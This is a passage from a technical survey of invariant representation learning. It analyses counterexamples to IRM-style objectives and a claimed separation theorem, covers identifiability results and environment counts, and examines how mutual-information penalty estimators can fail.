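The fourth row changes because a code that holds both bits is now conditionally invariant. A constant U makes the mutual information zero, and the decoder can reconstruct the whole input from Z. This split predicts as well as the true one but does not separate the causal features from the environment-specific ones.

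With unlimited data this does not harm the predictor, because the best predictor from both bits does not use colour. With finite data, the trained predictor may use it. Li and colleagues describe a mechanism called geometric skew. Most training images belong to a majority group in which the spurious feature matches the label. A classifier can sort these by the spurious feature and use the invariant feature only for the few that remain. This takes smaller weights than separating every image by the invariant feature, so training that favours small weights selects it. An invariant code that contains only shape would prevent this, so Li and colleagues add a penalty on I(X;Z), which favours the code that keeps the least information about the input.

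### Environments that the input reveals

Conditional invariance can also fail to exclude the whole input when the environment can be determined exactly from the input, for example because each clinic's camera leaves a distinctive border on its photographs. The environment E is then a function of X, so it adds no information once X is known, and I(Y;E | X) = 0 whatever the relation between X and Y. The split with the whole input in Z and a constant in U satisfies all three constraints, and no other split can have a lower prediction loss. This holds even if brightness indicates disease at one clinic and health at another, because a sufficiently flexible predictor can identify the clinic from the image and apply a separate rule to each, although this gives no basis for choosing a rule at a new clinic.

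The estimate of I(Y;E | Z) used by Li and colleagues has the same problem. If the code already identifies the environment, a classifier predicts Y no better when it is also given the environment, so the penalty is zero. The problem does not arise with coloured digits, but only because a single image does not reveal its environment.

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) gives an extreme case in which the label equals the environment throughout the training data. A code containing only the environment then solves the original IRM problem. More generally, a code equal to the environment satisfies conditional invariance because each of its values occurs in only one environment, so there are no label distributions to compare across environments. When labels are balanced in every environment, this code alone does not predict the label, but adding it to any other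 code makes the combination conditionally invariant.

### Spurious features that cancel

Spurious features can also be invariant in combination although each one varies. Let the label be −1 or +1, and let an image have a border and a background whose brightness depends on the label:

- In the first environment, the border is 3Y plus noise and the background is Y plus noise.
- In the second environment, the border is Y plus noise and the background is 3Y plus noise.

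The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Border and background each change their relation to the label between environments, but their sum is 4Y plus noise of variance 2 in both. Guessing the label from the sign of the sum is right 99.8% of the time, compared with 75% for shape. An invariant code containing shape and this sum is conditionally invariant if shape is independent of the noise given the label. The rank construction gives an independent environment code U, the rank of the difference between border and background among images with the same shape and sum. These codes pass every test, but in a new environment where both coefficients are −2, guessing from the sign of the sum is wrong 99.8% of the time.

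*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, some predictor that uses only non-invariant features satisfies the IRM constraints and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. Li and colleagues call features such as the sum pseudo-invariant, and say that, in the linear case, one additional environment can identify roughly one spurious feature. In this example, a third environment with different coefficients would show that the sum is not invariant. Adding a reconstruction or independence penalty would not, because the environment code can be chosen to satisfy both.

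### Mai and Han's theorem

Mai and Han offer a guarantee against such outcomes. Their paper on CmIR appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Its second theorem concerns the three-penalty objective in which R compares P(Y | Z) between environments, and it makes four assumptions:

- The label is independent of the environment.
- The encoder, decoder and predictor have sufficient capacity.
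- The data follow a causal model in which only the invariant components of the input influence the label, which is independent of the environment and of the spurious components.
- The weights on all three penalties grow without limit.

It concludes that the optimal solution has three properties:

1. The reconstruction error tends to zero.
2. Z is independent of the environment.
3. I(Y;U | Z,E) = 0, so U adds no information about the label once Z and the environment are known.

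A small counterexample, calculated directly rather than taken from the literature, shows that the second conclusion is false. Let shape be a fair bit that agrees with the label 75% of the time. Let colour be independent of both shape and label, with 30% of images red in one environment and 60% in the other. This satisfies even the strictest reading of the causal model, because colour is unrelated to the label.

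One degenerate split puts the whole input in Z and a constant in U. Reconstruction is exact and the mutual information is zero. Given shape 1, the label is 1 with probability 75% for either colour in either environment, so the invariance penalty is also zero. The prediction loss is 0.81 bits, the lowest that any function of the input can reach. Every term is at its minimum, so the split is optimal for any choice of weights, even as they grow without limit. Yet Z depends on the environment, because red inputs with shape 1 make up 15% of one environment and 30% of the other.

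The error in the proof occurs where Mai and Han argue by contradiction. They suppose that the distribution of Z differs between two environments and write the label distribution in each as

P(Y | E = e) = ∫ P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | E = e) dz.

The first factor is the same in both environments and the second is not. From this they infer that the two label distributions must differ, which would contradict the assumption that label and environment are independent. The inference fails because different weights can produce the same average. In the counterexample, red images with shape 1 make up 15% of all images in one environment and 30% in the other, while green images with shape 1 make up 35% and 20%. Both groups have a 75% chance of label 1, so moving images between them doesn't change the label distribution. For a binary label, the inference is safe only for codes with two values that predict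 the label differently, such as shape alone.

The other two conclusions hold in the counterexample, but they do not establish any separation. The first holds because Z contains the entire input, and the third because U is constant. More generally, with a single modality and cross-entropy as the loss, the third conclusion follows from the prediction loss alone. The whole-input split reaches the lowest possible loss with every penalty at zero, so at any other optimum the label must be as predictable from Z as from the full input, which means U adds no information about the label once Z is known.

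The true split, with shape in Z and colour in U, is also optimal in the counterexample and has all three properties. The counterexample therefore does not rule out a weaker theorem, that some optimum has all three. But the objective gives both splits the same score, so optimizing it does not favour the true one.

Mai and Han's third theorem has a similar problem. They claim that a predictor based on an invariant code has strictly lower worst-case risk in new environments than one based on the raw input, provided the code is conditionally invariant in all environments and retains enough information about the input. Under their causal model, the raw input itself meets both conditions, so the theorem would imply that a predictor has strictly lower risk than itself. To finish the proof, Mai and Han require the raw predictor's risk to vary enough between environments. They describe such variation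 as typical in practice but do not list it among the theorem's assumptions.

### What the implemented penalty changes

Mai and Han can reply that CmIR penalizes the difference between the invariant codes of a clip with and without added noise, instead of using the penalty in the theorem. An encoder that copied the whole input into Z would also copy the noise, which would make the implemented penalty positive, so this penalty does exclude an exact copy of the input for the simulated noise.

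Taken literally, this penalty also excludes nearly every other code. Gaussian noise can move a feature vector anywhere, so only a constant code stays exactly the same under it. A code that recognises smiles would have a small but nonzero penalty under moderate noise. If the weight on this penalty grew without limit, as the theorem assumes, it would seem to force a constant code and rule out good prediction.

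The networks have a way out that also undermines the reply. Multiply the invariant code by a small number δ, and divide it by δ again at the entrance to the predictor and the decoder:

Z′ = δZ, h′(Z′) = h(Z′/δ), r′(Z′,U) = r(Z′/δ,U).

Every prediction and reconstruction stays the same. The true mutual information is also unchanged, because rescaling is reversible. The inner products that CmIR uses in place of mutual information do not change either, because CmIR normalises the codes before computing them. But each difference between a clean and a noisy code is multiplied by δ. With δ = 0.01, the invariance penalty falls to a hundredth of its value, although the code contains the same information.

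In a network, this means smaller weights in the encoder's last layer and larger weights in the next layers. If nothing fixes the scale of the code, the penalty can come arbitrarily close to zero for any split, so it no longer favours one split over another, whatever its coefficient. This derivation assumes unrestricted weights, but CmIR trains with AdamW, an optimiser that pulls weights towards zero and so makes very large weights harder to reach. A normalisation layer at the encoder's output would block the rescaling, as would dividing the distance between codes by their overall spread.

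Mai and Han describe an alternative that compares the label predictions from the different noisy versions instead of the codes. Rescaling does not change the predictions, so it cannot reduce the penalty. However, Z can still contain spurious content that the predictor does not use, so it may again hold much more than the causes of the label.

### The reference ambiguity

Even when the true factors are independent and the first code is correct, the second code may not have a consistent meaning. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) call this the reference ambiguity in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*. In their setting, an unknown reversible process produces an image from two independent factors, such as a car's type and the viewpoint. The training data are pairs of images that show the same type of car from different viewpoints, with no labels for either factor.

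The pairs are enough to recover the type. An encoder can learn to give both images of a pair the same type code, which makes that code independent of the viewpoint. Reconstruction prevents the encoder from merging different types. The viewpoint code is correct if some fixed, reversible function turns it into the true viewpoint for every type of car. Szabó and colleagues prove that this cannot be guaranteed, because if at least two viewpoints are equally probable, some encoder and decoder reproduce the distribution of the data exactly with an incorrect viewpoint code.

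The proof constructs such an encoder by exchanging the codes of two equally probable viewpoints for some types of car but not for others. Because the two viewpoints are equally common, the exchange does not alter the distribution of the viewpoint code for any type, so that code stays independent of the type code. The decoder also receives the type, so it can undo the exchange and reconstruct exactly. The map printed in the 2017 paper sends both viewpoints to a single value, which a decoder could not undo. *Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer*, by Szabó, Hu and colleagues, corrects the map so that it exchanges them. That paper adds that "no statistical constraint on the encoded factors" can distinguish those factors from the true ones.

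The example in both papers has two types of car and a viewpoint angle spread evenly from −180° to 180°. The encoder stores the angle for the first type and the angle with its sign reversed for the second. The stored angles are spread evenly for both types, so the type can't be inferred from them. But a stored value of 30° means a viewpoint of 30° for the first type and −30° for the second. If the decoder combines the first car's viewpoint code with the second car's type code, it draws the second car from the mirrored viewpoint.

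The agreement code S xor N is the same construction applied to bits, since it stores the colour unchanged for one shape and reversed for the other. How the objective treats it depends on the relation between the true factors:

| Relation of colour to shape | True split (S, N) | Reversed split (S, S xor N) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, both colours equally common | independent codes | independent codes |
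| Independent, 30% red | independent codes | dependent codes |
| Correlated, as in the running example | dependent codes | independent codes |

The first case is the reference ambiguity, where the objective has the same value for both splits. In the second case, the reversal can be detected because the colours occur in unequal proportions, which is why the proposition requires two equally probable values. In the third, the mutual-information penalty is lower for the reversed code than for the true one.

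Szabó and colleagues observed the reference ambiguity in trained networks only on their more complex images. They also describe a cruder failure, the shortcut problem, in which the viewpoint code encodes the whole image and the decoder ignores the type code. They remove it with a discriminator that compares real pairs of images with pairs whose second image combines one car's type code with another car's viewpoint code. They prove that, at the global optimum, the combined image shows the type of car that its type code came from. The discriminator does not remove the reference ambiguity, because a mirrored viewpoint is still a realistic view of the right car.

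## Mathematical analysis: assumptions under which the separation can be proved

An objective is identifiable if every optimum recovers the true factors, up to a stated harmless ambiguity such as a change of units. The three-penalty objective is not identifiable, because degenerate splits such as (S, S xor N) can score at least as well as the true split. A proof of separation therefore needs further information about how the inputs are related or further assumptions about how the data arose. Existing proofs can establish what the invariant code contains, but most establish little about the environment code.

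### Rotating independent factors

Suppose every image comes from two independent Gaussian factors, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by 45°:

a′ = (a − b)/√2, b′ = (a + b)/√2.

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. The pair (a′, b′) therefore has the same distribution as (a, b), and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images. Two codes, one holding a′ and the other b′, allow perfect reconstruction and share no information, but each mixes the two factors equally.

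Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations preserve the distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. One can construct such a transformation by converting each factor to a Gaussian through its rank, rotating, and converting back. The conversion is needed because rotation alone would change some distributions, such as the uniform. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains the consequence using two models that generate identical data, although each factor in one depends on every factor in the other. A code that separates the factors of one model must therefore mix those of the other.

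The theorem concerns learning from inputs alone, for arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a method could exploit, but only if the method's built-in assumptions match it.

Labels and environments provide information that the theorem excludes. If the mean of b is 0 in one environment and 2 in another, the mean of a′ moves from 0 to −1.41, so an invariance penalty on the first code can detect the rotation.

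### Auxiliary variables

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned such shifts into a general theorem. A variational autoencoder is an encoder and decoder trained together as a probability model of the data. In their identifiable version, iVAE, the distribution of the factors depends on an observed auxiliary variable, which could be the environment, a class label or the time. The main assumptions are:

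- Given the auxiliary variable, the n factors are independent, and each follows a distribution from an exponential family with k adjustable parameters. For a Gaussian with varying mean and variance, k = 2.
- Different factor values always produce different inputs, apart from added noise.
- The auxiliary variable takes at least nk + 1 values, and the parameters change enough between them. Precisely, the matrix of parameter differences from the first value must be invertible.

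If the factors are Gaussian with means and variances that both change, and the decoder is sufficiently smooth, the model recovers each factor up to reordering and a transformation of that factor alone. If only the means change, the 45° rotation is possible again, because rotating the means along with the factors leaves the data unchanged.

The third assumption fails if the environment is the auxiliary variable and the causal factor has the same distribution in every environment. The causal factor's parameters then never change, so the matrix has a row of zeros and is not invertible, and the theorem does not apply.

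Including the label in the auxiliary variable can help, since the distribution of a causal factor usually differs between labels. It also helps with the first assumption in the running example, where shape and colour are correlated within each environment but independent once the label is known. The theorem assumes continuous factors, however, so it still does not cover that example. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew an extension to discrete inputs after finding an error in its proof.

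A practitioner can count the values of the auxiliary variable, but checking that the factors are independent given that variable would require observing the factors. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee for a trained iVAE also requires an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder family that contains the true distribution of the factors given the input, infinite data, and an optimiser that reaches the global maximum.

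### Pairs that share the causal factor

The separation is easier to prove with pairs of inputs that share a causal factor. In the car example of Szabó and colleagues, each image is x = f(v,c), where c is the type of car, v is the viewpoint and f is invertible. Training forces two images of the same type of car to have the same invariant code.

1. Fix a reference viewpoint v₀. Agreement means that Z(f(v,c)) = Z(f(v₀,c)) for every v. The right side does not involve v, so the invariant code is a function of the car type alone. Call it C(c).
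2. Suppose C gives two types, c₁ and c₂, the same value. Take one image of each from the same viewpoint. The images differ because f is reversible, but their invariant codes are equal.
3. If the environment code U depends only on the viewpoint, it is also equal for the two images. The decoder then receives identical codes and cannot reproduce both images. Exact reconstruction therefore rules out the supposition, and C is one-to-one.

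Szabó and colleagues use the third step when they write that different types must have different codes, "otherwise the autoencoder constraint cannot be satisfied". They do not state the condition on U. Without it, the shortcut problem can still occur, where Z is constant and U encodes the entire image. Their formula for this step also has the viewpoint encoder where the type encoder should be.

A mutual-information penalty does not repair the step, because a constant shares no information with anything. What would repair it is independence between U and the true car type. If there are finitely many types,

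I(c; Z,U) = I(c;Z) + I(c;U | Z).

Exact reconstruction makes the left side equal to H(c), the full information about the type. Since Z is a function of c, the last term is at most I(c;U), which is zero by assumption. So I(c;Z) = H(c), and the invariant code identifies the type. But the mutual-information penalty in the three-penalty objective compares U with the learned code Z, so it does not penalize U for containing the type when Z does not.

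The prediction loss fills part of the gap by encouraging Z to keep whatever the type reveals about the label. But if sedans and hatchbacks have the same label, Z can encode them identically, with the difference encoded only in U. So with shared-factor pairs, an optimal invariant code can contain no information about the viewpoint and be sufficient for prediction without containing the whole causal factor.

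Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a version for continuous factors that closes the gap in two other ways. Their pairs share all "content" factors exactly, while "style" factors may change. The factors need not be independent, and content may influence style. The theorems assume that:

- a smooth, reversible function with a smooth inverse produces the input;
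- the factors have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere;
- every style factor has some chance of changing within a pair, possibly along with others, and the new value can fall anywhere in some region around the old one;
- the number of content factors is known.

The first version requires the whole encoder to be smooth and reversible and makes the first coordinates of the code, one for each content factor, agree within pairs. This excludes the shortcut because the environment code has too few dimensions to hold every factor. With three content and two style factors, for example, it has only two coordinates, and a smooth reversible encoder cannot fit all five factors into them. The second version drops reversibility and instead adds a reward for high entropy in the content code, which a constant code does not have. Both versions recover the content up to a reversible transformation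 of the whole block, a property called block-identifiability, but they do not recover the style.

Someone who photographs an object twice may not know what else stayed the same between the photos. The theorem counts any feature that never changes within a pair as content, so pairs like CmIR's noisy copies would not exclude the smile from the content. The number of content factors is usually unknown too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did not know it in their own image experiments, where they used eight coordinates throughout.

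A probe can find style in the code even when content is block-identified. If style depends on content, a perfect content code still predicts it, and in one simulation such a code explained 80% of the variance in style.

### One theorem for many kinds of invariance

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases of one theorem. The theorem requires the selected part of the code to keep some known property the same across certain inputs or environments, and to retain all the information in the factors for which that property stays the same. The property could be the factors' exact values (as in paired views), their distribution (as in data from several environments) or the prediction error. The theorem proves that these two constraints block-identify the invariant factors.

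The theorem assumes that the size of the invariant block is known and that the invariance is "non-trivial", meaning that any smooth code that depends on another factor would not be invariant. This second assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The sum of border and background brightness in the earlier example violates this assumption. Whether such combinations exist depends on factors that a practitioner does not observe. The theorem can apply even if nobody knows why the environments differ, because the invariance does not have to come from a causal intervention.

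Yao and colleagues also prove that the remaining factors are not identifiable in general. They give two conditions for recovering these factors: the encoder must preserve all the information in the input, and the remaining factors must be independent of the invariant ones. In the formal proposition, they state that recovery is possible "only if" these conditions hold, but in the discussion they treat the conditions as sufficient.

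Independence and lossless reconstruction do not guarantee that the environment code can be interpreted without the causal factor. Suppose the environment-specific factors are two independent standard Gaussian variables, and the causal factor c is independent of both. Suppose also that the environment code is this pair rotated by an angle equal to c. The code has the same distribution for every c, so it is independent of c, and no information is lost because the decoder can use c to undo the rotation. Yet the environment code cannot be interpreted without c. This is a smooth case of the reference ambiguity.

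For a linear model, *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) recovers the invariant factors up to one reversible transformation shared by all environments. It recovers the environment-specific factors only up to a different transformation in each environment, so the same environment code could mean bright light at one clinic and a worn camera at another. The result also requires the two groups of factors to be uncorrelated, but shape and colour are correlated in the running example.

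### How many environments invariance needs

The linear analysis in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an exact threshold for the number of environments IRM needs to isolate the invariant features. The label Y is −1 or +1, and the input is an invertible linear mixture of invariant and environmental features. In environment e, the environmental features are Gaussian with mean Y·μₑ and variance σₑ² in each of their d dimensions. The solution of the IRM problem uses only the invariant features if there are more than d environments, and relies on environmental ones otherwise. The result assumes infinite data and environments that are not specially aligned.

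The threshold comes from counting equations. Let a one-dimensional code be a weighted sum of the environmental features, with weights p. Its mean is Y·(p·μₑ) and its variance is σₑ²‖p‖², so the log-odds of the label depend on the code through the ratio (p·μₑ)/σₑ². Conditional invariance requires

p·μₑ = κσₑ² for every environment e,

with the same constant κ. This gives E equations for d weights and κ. With at most d environments there is always a non-zero solution, and with more there is generally none.

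In the border and background example, the means are (3,1) and (1,3) and the variances are 1. With weights (1,1), the weighted sum has mean 4 in both environments, so it appears invariant. A third environment with means (−2,−2) gives −4, which shows that the sum is not invariant. A third environment with means (2,2) would not show this, because (2,2) lies on the line between the first two and gives 4 again. An additional environment therefore helps only if its means differ from the earlier ones in a new direction.

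*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proves that more than d environments are also enough for a different invariance objective, without assuming binary labels or Gaussian noise. Practitioners usually cannot check this condition because they cannot count the environmental features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* predicts that complex data will have far more environmental features than environments.

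The requirement depends on what a method has to recover. For ten factors or features, the results give:

| Target | Environments required | For ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor free of d environmental features | more than d | 11 |
| n hidden factors, Gaussian with changing means and variances (iVAE) | 2n + 1 | 21 |
| Network of dependencies among n hidden variables | at least 2n + number of links + 1 | 30 for a chain |
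| Causal graph among measured variables | one base and two auxiliary | 3 |

The third row is an earlier result, cited in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), that uses still more environments to also recover the direction of the links. It also assumes that the causal mechanisms among the hidden variables change sufficiently between environments. The last row comes from *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025). It needs so few environments because the causal variables are already measured, whereas an image encoder would have to find them first.

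*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also works with measured variables and gives three conditions for identifying the invariant set. Leaving out a true invariant predictor must break invariance, adding a spurious predictor must break it, and spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for missing invariant ones. The running example fails the first condition because leaving out shape leaves a constant predictor, which is also invariant.

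Exceeding the linear threshold does not guarantee separation when encoders are nonlinear. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that uses invariant features on nearly all the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere. This works because Gaussian features in many dimensions concentrate around their means, so the data from each environment occupy only a small region. The predictor nearly minimises the penalised objective, but in an environment with sufficiently different means it matches ERM on almost every input. If the correlations are reversed in that environment, its accuracy is almost zero. Avoiding this failure requires training environments that approximately cover the possible environments.

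### When more environments do not help

Two environments with different colour rates are enough for the full IRM problem to separate the two bits, shape and colour. But Kamath and colleagues showed that the version with a linear classifier can fail even with infinitely many environments.

A short calculation explains why. Code the bits as −1 and +1. Let shape disagree with the label at rate α in every environment and colour at rate β, which varies. Consider predictors that change sign when both bits flip. Such a predictor has two free values: f₁ when shape and colour are both +1, and f₂ when shape is +1 and colour is −1. For squared error, the slope that IRMv1 penalises is

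f₁²(1 − α − β + 2αβ) + f₂²(α + β − 2αβ) − f₁(1 − α − β) − f₂(β − α).

This expression is linear in β, so if it is zero at two colour rates, it is zero at all of them, and further environments add no constraint. For α = 0.1, the values f₁ = 0.956 and f₂ = 0.294 make it zero at every colour rate, although the prediction depends on colour. This is the predictor that did worse than ERM in Kamath and colleagues' test environment. Such solutions exist only when α is below about 0.146. Colored MNIST, the best-known test case, uses α = 0.25, where the only solutions of this form are the shape predictor and the constant zero, so the problem does not appear there.

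*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses a remedy for this case, which is to also require equal losses in all training environments. This excludes the faulty predictor, whose losses in the two training environments are 0.15 and 0.17, but not the shape predictor, whose loss is 0.18 in both.

Requiring equal losses across environments is wrong if the label noise varies between them. In Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, the causal predictor Y = X₁ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the constraint would reject it.

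### Features that are invariant only in training

If collecting more environments is impossible, another option is to choose the invariant code that holds the least information. Ahuja and colleagues proposed penalising the code's entropy in addition to requiring invariance. In the fully informative variant of the running example, this penalty breaks the tie between shape alone and the whole input. It selects shape, which has an entropy of 1 bit in the first environment, compared with 1.47 bits for the whole input.

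The guarantee covers linear classifiers. It requires that the invariant features be fully informative about the label and that their values in a new environment also occur in training. These conditions limit where the penalty can be relied on, because it favours simple representations whether or not they are causal.

The border and background show what happens when the invariant features are only partially informative. The sign of their sum and the shape are each a balanced bit, so both codes have an entropy of 1 bit. Both are also conditionally invariant in training. But the sign gives 0.98 bits of information about the label and shape gives 0.19, so the spurious code scores better on an objective that combines prediction, invariance and low entropy, whatever the penalty weight. The calculation is the same for Li and colleagues' penalty on I(X;Z), because each code is a function of the input.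 The bottleneck can still help in practice. On ten-class coloured digits, Li and colleagues measured 58% test accuracy for IRM and 72% for Ahuja and colleagues' combination of IRM with the bottleneck.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, also argue that the bottleneck can leave such features in the code. They prove that some code containing features invariant only in training has a total penalty no higher than that of a code with all the causal and all the falsely invariant features. But the comparison omits the prediction loss and the code with only causal features, so, unlike the border and background example, it does not show that the optimal code contains falsely invariant features.

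Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, penalise H(Z | Y), the entropy of the code once the label is known. They assume that IRM has already produced a code Z = aZᵢ + bZₛ, where Zᵢ is truly invariant and Zₛ is invariant only in training. Both parts are independent given the label, and both parts and the code have variance 1 given the label. It follows that a² + b² = 1, and a standard inequality then gives

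H(Z | Y) ≥ a²H(Zᵢ | Y) + b²H(Zₛ | Y).

If Zᵢ has the lower conditional entropy, the right side is smallest when b = 0, so minimising the entropy removes the spurious part.

The assumption that Zᵢ has lower entropy is hard to justify. Nguyen and colleagues interpret it to mean that Zᵢ predicts the label more accurately, but if both features are Gaussian with variance 1 given the label, their entropies are equal however far apart the class means are, and the method cannot choose between them. A practitioner could not check the assumption without first separating the two features.

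### Settling for a purified predictor

Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, set a narrower goal than identifying the factors. They want a code that keeps the causal content of a recommended item and drops content that merely reflects which users saw it. If W is the recorded user information, they maximise

I(Z;Y | W) − λ · I(Z;W).

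The proof requires that the item affect the outcome only through its causal part, given W, and that the non-causal part carry information about W that the causal part lacks. Adding the non-causal part to the code then leaves the first term unchanged and increases the penalty, so the causal part alone scores higher than both parts together for any positive λ.

The same criterion resolves the tie in the counterexample to Mai and Han's theorem, where colour is unrelated to the label and its frequency varies between environments. With the environment as W, the code holding only shape scores higher than the code holding the whole input. But the penalty also applies to causal content correlated with W. Felekis and colleagues prove that the full causal part is still preferable to any compressed version if λ is below a critical value. That value is the smallest ratio, over all possible compressions,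 of predictive information lost to penalty removed. Their assumptions make every ratio positive, but if there are infinitely many compressions, the ratios could approach zero, leaving no safe λ. In practice, the critical value is also unknown because it depends on the hidden causal part.

Source data cannot determine which mechanisms will stay the same in a new environment, so Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, assume only that the mechanism producing the label does not change, even if hidden variables affect both input and label. Under further assumptions about how a pretrained network represents those variables, the source data narrow the best predictor for the new environment to a set of candidates. They then train a predictor for the worst case in that set, without separating the causal factors from the rest.

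## Tests of mutual-information estimators used as penalties

The analysis so far has assumed that the mutual information I(Z;U) between the invariant code Z and the environment code U is known exactly. Computing it exactly requires the joint distribution of the two codes, but training provides only batches of examples. Systems therefore minimise a substitute, such as a bound fitted by a second network or a sum of products between the codes. Every common substitute can be at or near zero while the codes still share information.

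### Lower bounds from critics and classifiers

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced MINE, the critic-based estimate that ICIL uses as its penalty. Its value with critic T, written I_T, is a lower bound on the true mutual information. Multiplying the probability of every shuffled pair by exp T and rescaling the total to 1 gives the joint distribution that the critic implies. I_T equals the true mutual information minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true joint distribution from the implied one. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so the estimate is exact only if the critic captures the whole dependence.

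The encoder can lower I_T by removing shared information or by changing its form so that the critic misses more of it. Suppose Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and U consists of its decimals from the third place on. U copies part of Z, so the true mutual information is infinite. But the first two decimals of Z carry no information about U, so a critic that uses only them cannot give an estimate above zero. In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) object to using lower bounds as penalties because the bound can collapse without restricting the dependence.

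Belghazi and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value with a large enough critic network and enough data. For a critic with 1,000 parameters, outputs between −1 and 1, and the remaining constants set to 1, their formula for a sufficient sample size gives about 2.1 million examples for an error below 0.1 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) with 95% probability. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. However, the theorem also assumes a fixed distribution, and an encoder in training changes the distribution of its codes at every step.

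An adversarial classifier also gives a lower bound, on the information that Z holds about the environment E. If D(E|Z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct environment, then

H(E) − E[−log D(E|Z)] ≤ I(Z;E),

with equality only if the classifier's probabilities are the true ones. Training the encoder to increase the classifier's loss can overshoot. With two equally common environments, a classifier that always gives the wrong one 90% has a loss of 3.3 bits, well above the 1 bit of a random guess, yet reversing its answers identifies every environment. ICIL avoids this by rewarding uncertain outputs instead of wrong ones, but its reward still depends only on the current classifier.

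### CLUB and its conditional model

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, argued that a quantity to be minimised should be an upper bound. Their method fits a model q(U|Z) of the environment code given the invariant code, typically a Gaussian whose mean and variance a network computes from Z. With one average over true pairs of codes and one over shuffled pairs, the estimate is

I_CLUB = E_true[log q(U|Z)] − E_shuffled[log q(U|Z)].

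Each training step first improves the fit of q to the current batch, then updates the encoder to lower the estimate. A variant that uses less compute pairs each example with one random partner instead of with the whole batch.

If q is the true conditional distribution, I_CLUB is at least I(Z;U), and it is zero exactly when the codes are independent. The bound can be loose. For two standard Gaussian codes with correlation ρ, it is ρ²/(1 − ρ²) nats, while the true mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 these are 4.26 and 0.83. A loose bound can still work as a penalty, because a penalty mainly needs to be zero exactly when the codes are independent.

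In practice q is only an approximation. Write D(p‖q) for the divergence between a distribution p of pairs and the one that q implies. Expanding the definitions gives

I_CLUB = I(Z;U) + D(shuffled‖q) − D(true‖q).

The estimate stops being an upper bound exactly when the fitted model is closer to the shuffled pairs than to the true ones. Cheng and colleagues prove that it remains an upper bound otherwise.

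I_CLUB can be zero even when the codes share information. Let Z be a fair bit. When Z = 0, U is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and when Z = 1, U is a standard Gaussian. U reveals Z with probability 1, so the codes share one bit. But U has mean 0 and variance 1 in both cases, so a Gaussian model of U given Z fits the same distribution to both, and I_CLUB is zero. Like a critic, a conditional model can miss a dependence that it cannot represent.

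### Kernel and matrix-based measures

Kernel measures need no second network. The best known is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares two tables of similarities. For a batch of n examples, K lists the similarity of every pair of invariant codes, for instance exp(−distance²/2σ²), and L does the same for the environment codes. Then

HSIC = tr(KHLH)/n²,

where H subtracts the row and column means. The value is high when examples with similar invariant codes also have similar environment codes. With the Gaussian similarity above and unlimited data, it is zero only for independent codes.

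However, HSIC barely detects nonlinear dependence when the width σ is much larger than the distances between codes, because the similarity is then close to 1 − distance²/2σ² and HSIC becomes proportional to the sum of squared covariances. HSIC is also vulnerable to the rescaling that defeats CmIR's invariance penalty, since shrinking U by a factor δ shrinks HSIC by a factor of roughly δ². Setting σ from the typical distance between codes in each batch prevents this.

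Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, use a matrix-based measure of the information a code holds about its environment. They scale each similarity matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1 and define its entropy as S(K) = −log₂ tr(K²). This is 0 if all codes are identical and log₂ n if no two are similar. The estimate is

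S(K_Z) + S(K_E) − S(K_Z ∘ K_E),

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and rescales the result.

With a fixed kernel width, this estimate also depends on the scale of the codes. If two environments are the same size and K_E records only whether two examples come from the same environment, the estimate reaches its maximum of 1 bit when all codes lie far apart relative to the kernel width, even if the codes are independent of the environment. It is near zero when all codes lie close together, even if they identify the environment. The computation required also grows with the square of the batch size, which Pei and colleagues set at 32.

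### Orthogonality

The substitute that needs the least computation penalises products between the codes. The coordinate-by-coordinate products in Domain Separation Networks measure covariance, which misses nonlinear dependence. If z is a standard Gaussian, the covariance of z and z² − 1 is E[z³] − E[z] = 0, although z determines z² − 1.

CmIR, the sentiment system of Mai and Han, instead uses inner products of whole normalised codes, for every pairing of clips in a batch. If each clip has a single feature a and its two codes are (a, 0) and (0, a), the codes have identical content, but the inner product of any clip's first code with any clip's second code is zero. The weight on products between different clips therefore makes no difference here.

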